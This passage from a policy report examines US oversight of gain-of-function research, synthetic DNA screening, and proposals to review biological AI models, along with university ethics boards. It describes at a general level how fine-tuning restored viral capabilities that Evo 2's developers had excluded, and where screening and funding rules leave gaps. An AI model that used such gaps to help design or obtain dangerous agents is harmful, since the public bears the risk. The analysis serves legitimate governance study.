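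Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University went further and argued that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. The paused projects give some support to the concern about the policy's effects, but not to the claim about its motive. They included work on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. However, NIH selected these projects under the 2025 order, so they may not be a good guide to what the new panel would reject. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also reports concern that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

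Most of this argument is about laboratory work. The policy's treatment of computation has attracted less attention, although it determines how much of the system applies to AI.

### The clause on computation

The policy applies when a proposal includes creating or modifying a biological agent in a way that would count as DGOF or potential DGOF, even if the design came from in silico research. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The clause expressly includes building computational models and using them to "design novel forms of biological agents". A researcher may therefore use federal money to design an agent that they could not use it to make.

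Computational research is "not prohibited" under the policy, but that does not make it exempt. The policy counts bioinformatics as life-sciences research and asks for an attestation with every life-sciences proposal, so a computational biologist applying for a federal grant would apparently have to sign one. The applicant would almost always attest that the work is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, however risky the design, because both are defined as research *with a biological agent* and a team that works only with software does not handle one.

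The policy considers information hazards, meaning harm that comes from knowledge itself, only when a project also involves physical work. A detailed design for a dangerous agent is an example of such a hazard. This limit fits awkwardly with the rest of the document, which requires researchers to consider "informational" risks when they classify a project and includes information hazards in its definition of serious harm to society.

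The policy's only firm limit on computational research depends on who does the work and where. It bars federal funding for a harmless protein-modelling project in a country of concern but allows it for a laboratory in the United States to design something far more dangerous.

Section 6.2.2 of the 2024 policy only encouraged voluntary attention to in silico research. That guidance was weak and never came into effect, but it was at least addressed to the people closest to the research. The July 2026 policy contains no equivalent request. Instead, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including in silico research.

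Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this group as a new oversight body that will review how researchers use and develop AI. The U.S. Government document gives the group a smaller role, with no deadline for its first meeting, no named members, and no power to examine or stop projects. The government chose to monitor the field without regulating it, although, as Nextgov points out, the administration's own AI Action Plan had warned a year earlier, in July 2025, that AI could give malicious actors new ways to synthesise harmful pathogens.

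There is a reasonable case for that choice. Most computational biology is harmless, and a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. Reviewing the plan to build the design puts the check where the physical danger begins and where biosafety staff know what to look for. In 2023, the government's advisory board also advised against reviewing in silico research.

The case is strongest when the same institution designs and builds the agent, and weaker when others can obtain the design or the model that produced it. The designer may publish the work without planning to build anything, and the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review of manuscripts describing potential DGOF. Another laboratory that then applies for a federal grant to make the agent will face review, but a builder who doesn't need a grant will not, and by then nobody can withdraw the design.

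The policy would probably not have covered the toxic-molecule search by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals either. The company's NIH funding might have made it a covered institution, but the search involved no laboratory work and looked for toxic chemicals, most of which are not biological agents.

### One design at three institutions

Suppose three US institutions with no foreign partners use the same biological AI model to design a modified agent, and making the agent would count as DGOF.

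The first is a university with federal life-sciences funding whose team does only design work. The researcher attests that the project is not DGOF, and the certifying official signs the application. The IRE has no duty to assess the design, and the ITPRB will not see it, except perhaps in a random audit of negative attestations. The auditors would probably have to conclude that the attestation was correct. The university may set stricter rules, but the policy does not require it to.

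The second university has the same kind of funding, but its team also wants to build the agent, so the policy applies. If the proposal openly aims at one of the seven outcomes and could cause serious harm, no federal agency may fund it. If the outcome is only possible, the proposal goes through the IRE and the ITPRB, and the team may have to change the experiment. If the team decides to build the agent halfway through a project that began as pure design, it must stop and report before continuing. In each case, the review starts after the model has produced the design or, at best, while it is doing so.

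The second university would face a weaker rule if a company or charity paid for the construction, because the ban applies only to federally funded work. For privately funded work, the policy "strongly" encourages the university to assess the risks and have procedures for stopping DGOF. An institution with federal life-sciences funding must still check all its life-sciences research against the definitions and report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF to its main federal funder once a year, but that report could arrive months after the experiment had ended.

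The third institution is a company that receives no federal money and both designs and builds the agent. Under the policy it has no duty to attest, set up an IRE or tell anyone. The policy strongly encourages the company to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that not doing so may affect its later eligibility for federal funding and contracts. That warning could influence a biotechnology firm that hopes for a government grant, but it would do little to restrain one with no such plans. The select-agent regulations might still cover the finished agent, but not the design.

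The policy's definition of a research institution includes corporations, and a company that accepts federal life-sciences money takes on the same duties as a university. Coverage depends on this funding, however, and most frontier AI work does not rely on life-sciences grants. The policy is unclear about a company with a federal contract for software but no life-sciences funding. Such a company is not on the list of covered entities, and the passage encouraging voluntary oversight addresses institutions that "do not receive federal funding" at all.

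The government acknowledges this limit in the policy's first footnote, where it writes that stopping all DGOF by American organisations will require "additional statutory action". A working group will explore regulation and legislation that could cover privately funded research. But the footnote concerns DGOF, so a law that only extended the existing definitions to every company would still not cover computational design.

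### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Turning a design into a physical agent often involves buying synthetic DNA or printing it on a benchtop machine. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a second policy under Executive Order 14292 to control this step. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the policy came 15 months after the order's deadline. The rules will take full effect in October 2027.

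Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved "Adherent Suppliers". The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, according to CITI Program's guide for research organisations, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the services that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers.

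A supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, to a verified screener. It must also check the customer's identity, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions. As with the July policy, a buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

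Unlike the attestation in the July policy, this check does not rely on the customer to recognise the danger, because the supplier examines the sequence itself. The supplier can therefore catch a dangerous order from a university researcher who mistakenly classified the project as harmless.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives the views of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes the policy, but he objects to the 50-nucleotide threshold, which leaves shorter pieces unscreened, and expects institutions' biosafety officers to have a heavy workload. Gronvall points out that researchers can modify DNA without ordering it, and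 that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old machines, but they do not have to.

The duty to buy from approved suppliers, like the DGOF ban, depends on federal money, so the company in the example could order from a supplier that screens nobody. Some suppliers may screen all their customers because running two systems is inconvenient, and Esvelt hopes that they will. NTI observes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that would cover every supplier, whoever the buyer is. NTI campaigns for such laws, but major American synthesis companies have also endorsed legislation for the whole market, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

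AI developers have no duties under the DNA policy. A company can train and release a biological model without testing whether its designs would pass a screener or telling NIST what the model can do. The screener then has to recognise whatever the model's users order, including sequences unlike any known pathogen. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. These tests could improve screening, but the burden would still fall on the companies that sell DNA.

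## Proposals to extend life-sciences review to AI

The July 2026 policy places few limits on purely computational research, but since at least 2023 researchers have proposed ways to bring AI work under review, mostly by borrowing from the life-sciences system. The proposals differ in what they would review: the research project, the finished model, its training data, or a dangerous ability once someone has measured it. That choice largely determines who reviews the work and whether the rules cover companies.

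### Federal review and tests before release

The most direct proposal is in *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a short policy briefing from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The centre suggests that Congress extend federal dual-use oversight to in silico research and the private sector. An act of Congress could bind companies that take no federal money. The centre also wants standards for evaluating models and a process for deciding which sensitive US datasets should be open only to approved users.

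The centre expects the Department of Commerce and the funding agencies to play key roles, but does not specify who would review a project or whether the reviewer could stop it. It considers the current risks low and wants a narrow law aimed at pathogens that could kill people on a global scale.

A reviewer of computational work would need some equivalent of the seven effects that trigger review in the laboratory. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) supplied one by identifying what an AI model would have to do to help produce each effect. They called these abilities capabilities of concern. For example, the capability for weakening a vaccine is generating viral variants that escape immunity. The capabilities are not tied to particular pathogens. Pannu and her colleagues accept that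 lists of pathogens make rules easy to follow, but argue that such lists adapt poorly to new technology and can make people less watchful.

Under this scheme, each model is tested for the capabilities before its developer deploys it. Both the thresholds for the test results and the responses to crossing them are set in advance. The developer might remove data from training, make the model "unlearn" certain information, limit access to approved users, or submit the model to the government for a risk-benefit assessment. *AI and biosecurity: the need for governance*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Pannu and others, also urged testing before release.

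A basic weakness of the DURC policies was that they depended on researchers noticing that a project was risky. Testing the model itself avoids this problem, but hardly anyone had built the tests. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues reported in the journal version of *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that no third party had yet published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, had pledged to evaluate their models before release, but the pledge did not define the dangerous capabilities.

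Testing itself can also be dangerous. To find out whether a model's design for a more transmissible virus works, somebody would have to make the virus. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, in which a harmless task stands in for the dangerous one. A good proxy has to predict performance on the dangerous task, and nobody can safely check directly whether it does.

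### Controls on training data

Bloomfield, Pannu and another group of co-authors later moved the check to an earlier point. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, they propose five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it:

- **BDL-0** covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- **BDL-1** covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Users would get managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads.
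- **BDL-2** covers data on traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. Users would also have to prove their identity.
- **BDL-3** covers data on how viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment. Each use would need approval.
- **BDL-4** covers data on variants that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at escaping immunity than known natural strains, from virus families likely to cause human pandemics. Users would face screening before they got access.

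Data at the top two levels would stay inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved users run their code. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Only checked results leave the system, and the proposal would bar users from exporting the raw weights of models trained on high-hazard data. A decision about data could therefore determine whether anyone may release a model trained on it.

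The lead scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification within a guaranteed time. An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists and committees could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to all scientists, including those in companies, so the proposal needs Congress to act. NIH could issue a first version if Congress were slow, but that version would again apply only to institutions NIH funds.

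The Board's rules would refer to things a committee can look up, such as the virus family, the type of data and the quantity. Biosafety staff had complained that they had to guess what words like "reasonably" meant. This design addresses that complaint better than the July 2026 policy does.

However, the governance scheme covers only newly created data, so the viral genomes already in public databases would remain available. It also rests on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for training dangerous models. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the scheme's levels will be in the wrong order and, as the paper acknowledges, would have to be revised.

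### Thresholds with responses attached

RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, December 2026) broadens the threshold idea. It lists hazardous capabilities that biological tools might gain, sets a risk threshold for each, and matches it to a policy response, an approach it calls an "if-then" strategy. Some of the responses are preparations that policymakers can make before a tool reaches the threshold. The creation of a certain dataset can also prompt officials to start watching for the capability it could produce.

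The approach has support among specialists. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants in workshop sessions strongly favoured concrete triggers with predefined responses. Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, has also called for clear triggers for action before a crisis. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough.

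Thresholds let people agree on a response without first agreeing on whether, or when, the danger will arrive. No committee has to read every proposal, and most developers would carry on as before. But somebody has to measure the tools, including those that academics post online without a paper, and somebody needs the legal power to carry out the response. Harvard's Belfer Center points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for requiring review before deployment or ordering a developer to stop. Without one, a threshold binds only the companies that agree to it.

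The response that a threshold triggers matters as much as the threshold itself. Pannu and colleagues looked at 12 AI developers in March 2024 and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published biological thresholds. One of Anthropic's early thresholds was precise, but the response it required was mild. The threshold was a gain of more than 25% in the accuracy of non-experts on questions relevant to bioweapons, compared with using Google alone, and crossing it required a discussion with experts.

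### Assessment inside the institution

Other proposals leave the decision with the organisation that does the work. Hattab and colleagues (2026), in *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence*, adapt an institutional assessment from existing dual-use frameworks to AI work in biology and medicine. It has three phases:

1. **Identification.** The institution establishes whether a project raises dual-use concerns.
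2. **Risk-benefit analysis.** It weighs what the work could contribute against how somebody could misuse it.
3. **Iterative review and decision.** It decides how to proceed, and revisits the decision as the work develops.

The last phase probably matters more for a model than for a laboratory experiment. A developer can change a model's risk by retraining it, connecting it to automated laboratory equipment or publishing its weights. The practical tips are for individual researchers, research groups and institutions. The paper presents the assessment as a form of self-governance alongside legal compliance, so a company would adopt it only by choice or if another rule required it.

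Jim Brase told the National Academies workshop of April 2025 that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was already extending its dual-use reviews to computational research. He added that the laboratory lacked the tools and policies to make consistent decisions about releasing data and models.

The National Academies workshop was about publishing computational results, but several speakers thought publication was the wrong place for the main check. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan scientist and an original member of the NSABB, described a committee that the American Society for Microbiology created after the H5N1 dispute. The committee had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. A rejected author can also try another journal. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that many developers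 of these tools ignore journals and post their models online.

Participants discussed a tiered review as an alternative. Most projects would pass quickly, but a "yes" to a question such as whether a model could increase a pathogen's virulence would lead to a closer look. They also discussed registering computational projects before work starts. They did not settle who would keep the register, but suggested either an institutional body like those for laboratory research or a new external one.

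The speakers disagreed about who should be responsible for oversight. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, did not want researchers to be responsible for running a tiered system. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological models, thought researchers understood the risks of their own systems better than funders could. Imperiale replied that researchers know their subject but often miss its dangers, and said he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention before he joined the NSABB. Brase expected government funders to turn to research institutions for guidance. The National Academies recorded these as individual views.

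EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that makes protein models, tests each model internally and then asks outside experts whether it makes harm more likely and whether the benefits of release outweigh the risks. Before releasing its model ESM3, the company removed millions of viral sequences from the training data. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale said that the experts had agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. That instruction keeps speculation out of the review, but it also lets the developer narrow what the reviewers consider.

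Reviewing projects one at a time has another limit, which participants called aggregation. One study may show how to get from A to B and another how to get from B to C. Neither looks dangerous to its own committee, even if getting from A to C would be dangerous. A university committee is unlikely to notice this unless it also follows what other institutions publish.

### A dual-use category for general-purpose AI

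The proposals so far concern biology, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, made an early case for applying DURC to general-purpose systems. They pointed out that the Fink report's definition of dual-use research is not limited to the life sciences, and they rewrote the seven biological categories for generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). The table compares their version with the capabilities that Pannu and colleagues listed for biology.

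| Effect on a biological agent | Capability of a biological AI model (Pannu and colleagues) | Equivalent for generative AI (Grinbaum and Adomaitis) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it more harmful | Designing greater virulence | Producing persuasive disinformation and deepfakes, or improving cyberattacks |
| Weakens immunity or vaccines | Generating variants that escape immunity | Outpacing defences such as watermarks and fact-checking |
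| Helps it resist treatment or escape detection | Designing drug resistance, or sequences that DNA screening misses | Behaving in ways that are hard to predict or detect |
| Makes it more stable or easier to spread | Designing stability or transmission traits | Disguising malicious code, or producing harmful text faster than people can control it |
| Changes what it can infect | Adapting animal pathogens to people | Cutting the cost of attacks, so that more people can attempt them |
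| Makes a population more susceptible | Designing traits that make particular groups vulnerable | Making society dependent on AI-generated content |
| Creates a new agent or recreates an extinct one | Guiding the synthesis of a pathogen from scratch | Creating new kinds of harm, or automating known ones such as phishing |

The biological column mostly lists tasks that somebody could test, but several entries in the last column describe the effects of a whole technology after millions of people have adopted it. No single experiment makes society dependent on AI-generated content, so a committee could not use that criterion to decide whether a project may proceed. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that almost any capable language model would meet at least one of the criteria, and they conclude that research on powerful generative AI, including large language models, should count as DURC. In the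 life sciences, by contrast, the DURC category was useful because it picked out a small fraction of the field.

A narrower reading would be easier for a review committee to apply. An AI experiment of concern could be a project that aims to produce one of these effects or would foreseeably do so. Training a model to write malicious code that security software cannot recognise would qualify, as would building a tool to strip watermarks from AI-generated text, but ordinary work to make a language model more accurate would not. This reading would still miss abilities that emerge unexpectedly during training.

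Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommended running standard tests for deliberate abuse, having independent people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and publishing the results alongside the model. They did not propose a ban or a review committee. They also wanted explicit rules for sharing responsibility among those who design a model, choose its data, sell it and use it, so that researchers would not be liable for everything their system might later do. They conceded that the framework lacks "teeth" where developers do not depend on public money, and saw much of its value as symbolic and political.

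### Whose committee would have reviewed Evo 2?

These proposals would divide oversight of projects like Evo 2, a genome model. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, built it with universities and the chip company NVIDIA, and they described it in a paper in February 2025. No DURC committee had to review the project, because the policies then in force covered only laboratory work with listed agents.

The developers decided for themselves to leave out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. They checked the effect with ProteinGym, an existing benchmark for predicting how mutations change proteins, and found that Evo 2 did poorly on viruses that infect people. The paper's many authors included Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, who later co-wrote the data-level proposal, so the project had access to people who worked on biosecurity.

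Pannu, Hernandez-Boussard and others then tested how well the precaution held. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, they report fine-tuning Evo 2 (training the finished model further) on sequences from human-infecting viruses. The new version was better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The researchers tested only prediction and did not use the model to build a virus. Their results still show that a decision about training data can lose some of its effect once other people have the weights.

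An October 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences to the Department of Commerce if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations. Pannu and colleagues cite Evo 2 as a model above that threshold, but the new administration revoked the order in January 2025, the month before the Evo 2 paper appeared. Although the rule did not require a review, it applied regardless of who had paid for the work.

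The proposals would have produced quite different results:

| Proposal | Would it have covered Evo 2? | Who would have decided? | Would it bind NVIDIA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight of in silico work (Center for Health Security) | Only if the project met the definition of concern | Unsettled; on the present US pattern, institutional committees, with a national panel for harder cases | Yes |
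| Capability tests (Pannu and colleagues) | Yes, before release | The developers, unless a result sent the model to the government | Only if the law required the tests |
| Biosecurity data levels | No, because its training data already existed | Nobody; for new data, an institutional or regional committee under the Pathogen Data Board | Yes, for new data |
| If-then thresholds (Berke and colleagues) | Only if it crossed a threshold | Whichever body had the power to carry out the response | Only if a law or agreement did so |
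| Institutional assessment (Hattab and colleagues) | Yes | Each partner, for its own work | Only if NVIDIA adopted it |
| DURC for generative AI (Grinbaum and Adomaitis) | Arguably, as a generative model | Nobody in particular; independent testers would publish results | No means of enforcement |

A federal review of Evo 2 might well have ended at the first question. The developers were not trying to make a pathogen more dangerous and had removed the most obviously relevant data, so the lead researcher could honestly have reported no concern. The later fine-tuning would have been much easier to recognise as risky, and a committee at the fine-tuners' institutions could have examined it. But a US committee has no authority over someone abroad who downloads the weights and repeats the work. Pre-release testing would have caught this problem only if the testers had fine-tuned the model first.

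Oddly, the data levels would not have required the fine-tuners to get permission to use the genomes that Evo 2's developers left out. Those genomes belong mainly in BDL-1, but they were already public. If the fine-tuners had instead produced new laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a human virus, they would have needed a committee's approval wherever they worked, and might have had to keep the resulting model inside the secure system.

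Joint projects like this one also expose a gap in the institutional approach. A nonprofit, several universities and a company could each assess the same model and reach different conclusions. Unless the partners agreed beforehand whose decision was final, a refusal by one committee might remove its institution from the project without stopping the work.

### Objections and replies

**An AI design involves no physical material to control.** It is a prediction and cannot infect anyone, so CSET's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, argues for safeguards at several stages, including the purchase of materials. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the steps from an intention to an idea, then to data such as a genome, and finally to a live organism that somebody has to grow and test. Screening DNA orders intervenes at the step where the danger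 becomes physical.

Pannu and colleagues support compulsory DNA screening but consider it insufficient, because people outside the screening rules can use a published design. The November 2026 policy would still leave many people outside those rules. The objection is therefore a good reason to treat a design less strictly than a live agent, but a weaker reason to ignore the release of a model that could supply designs to anyone. Oversight could also cover some physical work, because new pathogen data usually comes from laboratories and is expensive to produce.

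**AI models are easy to copy.** The developers of an earlier genome model had also excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. According to Pannu and colleagues, other scientists fine-tuned the model on such viruses within a few weeks. At the National Academies workshop, Brase doubted that tiered access would work, because a product is out of its maker's control once anybody has access to it. Patangay added that people can move computational work to another country far more easily than a laboratory.

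Some participants drew the opposite lesson and suggested that developers start with limited access and widen it as they learn about the risks. Early review is more valuable because review is useless once a model has been copied. But controlled access costs money that academic groups and small start-ups lack, as Jaime Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop. It also works only if comparable models are not freely available elsewhere. The data-level proposal acknowledges that its system will be workable in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

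**Frontier developers receive little public funding to attach conditions to.** Both the Center for Health Security's proposal and the data levels therefore rely on legislation, as do the bills aimed at these companies. Private funders offer a partial substitute. Under the Bio Funders Compact, which NTI launched in 2024, funders such as foundations and venture capitalists agree to include biosecurity review in their funding decisions. Yassif said the founding members had increasingly turned their attention to AI models. The compact covers work that no government pays for, but only where the funder has signed, and a company that finances research from its own revenue has no outside funder to require a review.

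**Too few people are qualified to review the work.** James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA synthesis company, went through a long review of a paper on weaknesses in DNA screening. He told the National Academies workshop that the reviewers' opinions depended on their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious had the most influence, because information was cut from the paper until everyone was satisfied. More reviewers of the same kind would not have solved this problem. Diggans wanted agreed definitions of what counts as hazardous information.

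For life-sciences review, the Institute for Progress has suggested that institutions needing help should be able to request money for oversight in their grants. It also wants NIH to publish examples of good institutional reviews, and a shared digital questionnaire to make committees more consistent. All three ideas could apply to AI, although the questionnaire's quality would depend on how much its writers know. The regional committees in the data-level proposal would also let small institutions share scarce experts. But if cases increase faster than experts, committees may start approving projects without much thought. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends institutional dual-use review as one safeguard but warns that human review can become perfunctory.

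How much review would burden harmless work depends on what triggers it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a new sequence is not dangerous just because it is new. A serious biological threat would probably also need traits such as efficient replication, transmissibility and virulence, so evaluators should focus on capabilities linked to large-scale harm. Capability tests and data levels largely follow this principle, but registering every computational project would not. Classifying all powerful generative AI as dual-use research of concern (DURC) would be broader still.

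Even narrow precautions can harm useful research. Sofroniew said that removing viral data from ESM3 had made it less useful to researchers who study viruses and develop vaccines. A committee that considers only the misuse a precaution prevents will underestimate this harm, so the people who lose access should have some say in the decision.

**It is unclear how much risk the tools add.** Two small studies from 2023 and 2024 found that people with access to leading language models did not plan biological attacks significantly better than people with only a search engine. Pannu and colleagues caution against treating these results as definitive. The studies tested models from mid-2023, which are far behind those of late 2026, and did not test models trained on biological data. Gitter noted at the workshop that older non-AI methods can match AI tools on some tasks, such as predicting the traits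 of viruses. The experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 show that viral data improves predictions about viruses, but they do not show that a user could make a working pathogen. Hattab and colleagues describe the size of the effect as contested.

This uncertainty weakens the case for broad restrictions more than the case for testing. Regulators can require tests without assuming that a model is dangerous, and if most biological models turned out to lack the capabilities of concern, regulators would have good grounds to leave them alone. If-then thresholds also suit this uncertainty, because they delay restrictions until there is evidence of a dangerous capability. They are riskier for open models, because the developer can no longer withdraw the weights if the first convincing evidence comes after release.

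## University boards: Stanford's ethics review and Germany's security-research committees

Most American research universities already have an institutional review board (IRB), but these boards are not well suited to reviewing dual-use AI research. An IRB protects the people whom researchers study, and federal rules largely keep it from considering risks to anyone else.

An institutional review board (IRB) reviews only research about people. Boards such as Stanford University's treat studies of algorithms as outside their remit, according to Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*. Most AI research therefore never reaches an IRB. When a study does involve people, under federal regulations (45 CFR 46.111) the board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a team recruited volunteers to find out whether a chatbot helps them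 plan a laboratory procedure, the IRB would check that the volunteers had consented and that the team protected their data, but it would not consider how others might use the findings.

The restriction sensibly prevents a board from blocking a study because its members dislike the policies that the results might support. But it also keeps boards from considering misuse, the kind of harm that makes research dual-use. The institutional review entity (IRE) under the July 2026 policy considers misuse, but only in the life sciences.

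### The Linux kernel study

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into the kernel, or core, of Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. Under false names, they emailed small patches to the kernel's maintainers. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced more serious ones. The researchers said they stepped in before anyone merged the flawed code.

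Wu and Lu had not consulted their IRB beforehand, because they did not think of the work as research on people. After critics objected, the IRB reviewed the study, agreed that it was not human research and issued an exemption letter. The Linux maintainers disagreed, because the researchers had deceived them and used up their time. In April 2021, after more poor patches arrived from the same research group, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. Its computer science department suspended the research, and Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. Linux developers then had to recheck more than 400 earlier contributions from the university, most of which were sound.

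The IRB could have protected the maintainers if it had counted them as research subjects. Even then, it would have had to ignore the risk that other people would copy the published method. Only the Linux project, which controlled something the researchers needed, imposed a real penalty, and it did so months after the experiment.

### How Stanford's review works

In 2020 a group at Stanford set up a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), for the risks to society that an IRB leaves out. No law required researchers to take part, so the group attached the review to money. It made an arrangement with the university's institute for human-centred AI, which awards internal grants. The process runs as follows:

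1. Applicants add a statement of between one and several pages to their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, set out principles that researchers in their field should follow, and explain how their own design applies those principles. They also have to consider what would happen if a company outside their control replicated the work.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit as usual and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.
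3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers do not see the scores, which help the panel choose the proposals to discuss at a meeting.
4. The panel clears some proposals and asks the other applicants to respond to its comments. One of the panel's chairs handles the exchange, by email or in a meeting.
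5. The panel sends the institute a recommendation, and the institute releases the money once the process is complete. Researchers revisit the issues each year in their grant report.

The institute insisted on keeping the final decision, so the panel can delay a grant but cannot refuse one.

Stanford requires applicants to explain the design because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a similar problem with public research funders, which ask applicants about the impact of their work but word the question so positively that applicants have little reason to mention harm. Stanford could at least hold up the grant if a statement was evasive.

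### What happened in the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in about a year. It asked for a response from all six applicants for large grants and from 10 of the 35 applicants for smaller seed grants (29%). Three of the seed-grant teams went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

Dual use was one of the issues the panel raised most often, along with harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and the failure to include affected people in the research. One seed-grant team wanted to build models that interpret satellite and other remote-sensing data for environmental purposes. The team acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that these governments already had the resources to build their own. It promised to work only on environmental applications. The panel replied that naming a possible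 misuse does nothing to prevent it. It also questioned the assumption that governments would prefer other data, but cleared the project without asking the team to respond.

Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which employers or repressive governments could use to monitor people. The panel asked for specific safeguards, but the team's reply covered only data protection and not what would happen once somebody commercialised the technology. After further discussion, the researchers promised to explain the privacy features of their design in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this. The promise might influence other developers, but it would not stop anyone from building a version without the safeguards.

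Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked for a response. All 23 were willing to go through the review again. In interviews, researchers said they wanted more help thinking through the issues, which suggests they saw the review as more than paperwork.

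These results are good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review, but much weaker evidence that it reduces risk, because the survey measured researchers' own impressions and had no earlier measurements for comparison. A few interviewees had chosen the grant programme partly because of the review, so they were probably more sympathetic than most. The survey did not include recipients of large grants, whom the panel had questioned most.

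Stanford kept the scheme after the trial, and its AI institute continued to ask for the statements in later rounds of seed grants. The scheme still applies only where a funder agrees to take part.

### Germany's committees

Germany took a different route after the H5N1 bird flu dispute. In an interview with Dreyer (2026), *Militärforschung*, Britta Siegmund, a vice-president of the German Research Foundation (DFG), recalls a long debate about whether to regulate risky research by law, in which scientists argued that they should regulate themselves. In 2014 the DFG, the country's main funder of academic research, agreed with the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, to set up a Joint Committee on security-relevant research. Siegmund now co-chairs it.

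The Joint Committee leaves individual projects to the institutions. According to Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research*, it mainly promotes and guides local committees for ethics in security-relevant research, known by the German abbreviation KEF. It gives them model statutes and a list of guiding questions, and surveys them about their cases.

The Joint Committee's fifth report, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert's *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (2024), counted at least 122 KEFs or comparable bodies, which advised more than 300 institutions. Some serve a single university, while others are shared, such as the joint committee of fifteen Bavarian universities of applied sciences. About a third of the institutions rely on a single commissioner instead of a committee.

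The committees handle few cases. Four surveys recorded at least 124 between 2016 and 2023, or about one per committee in eight years. The committees gave a wholly negative opinion in nine of them. The true number of cases is certainly higher, because only 72 of the 142 contact persons answered the latest survey. The Joint Committee has since issued another report, which the DFG announced in *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026).

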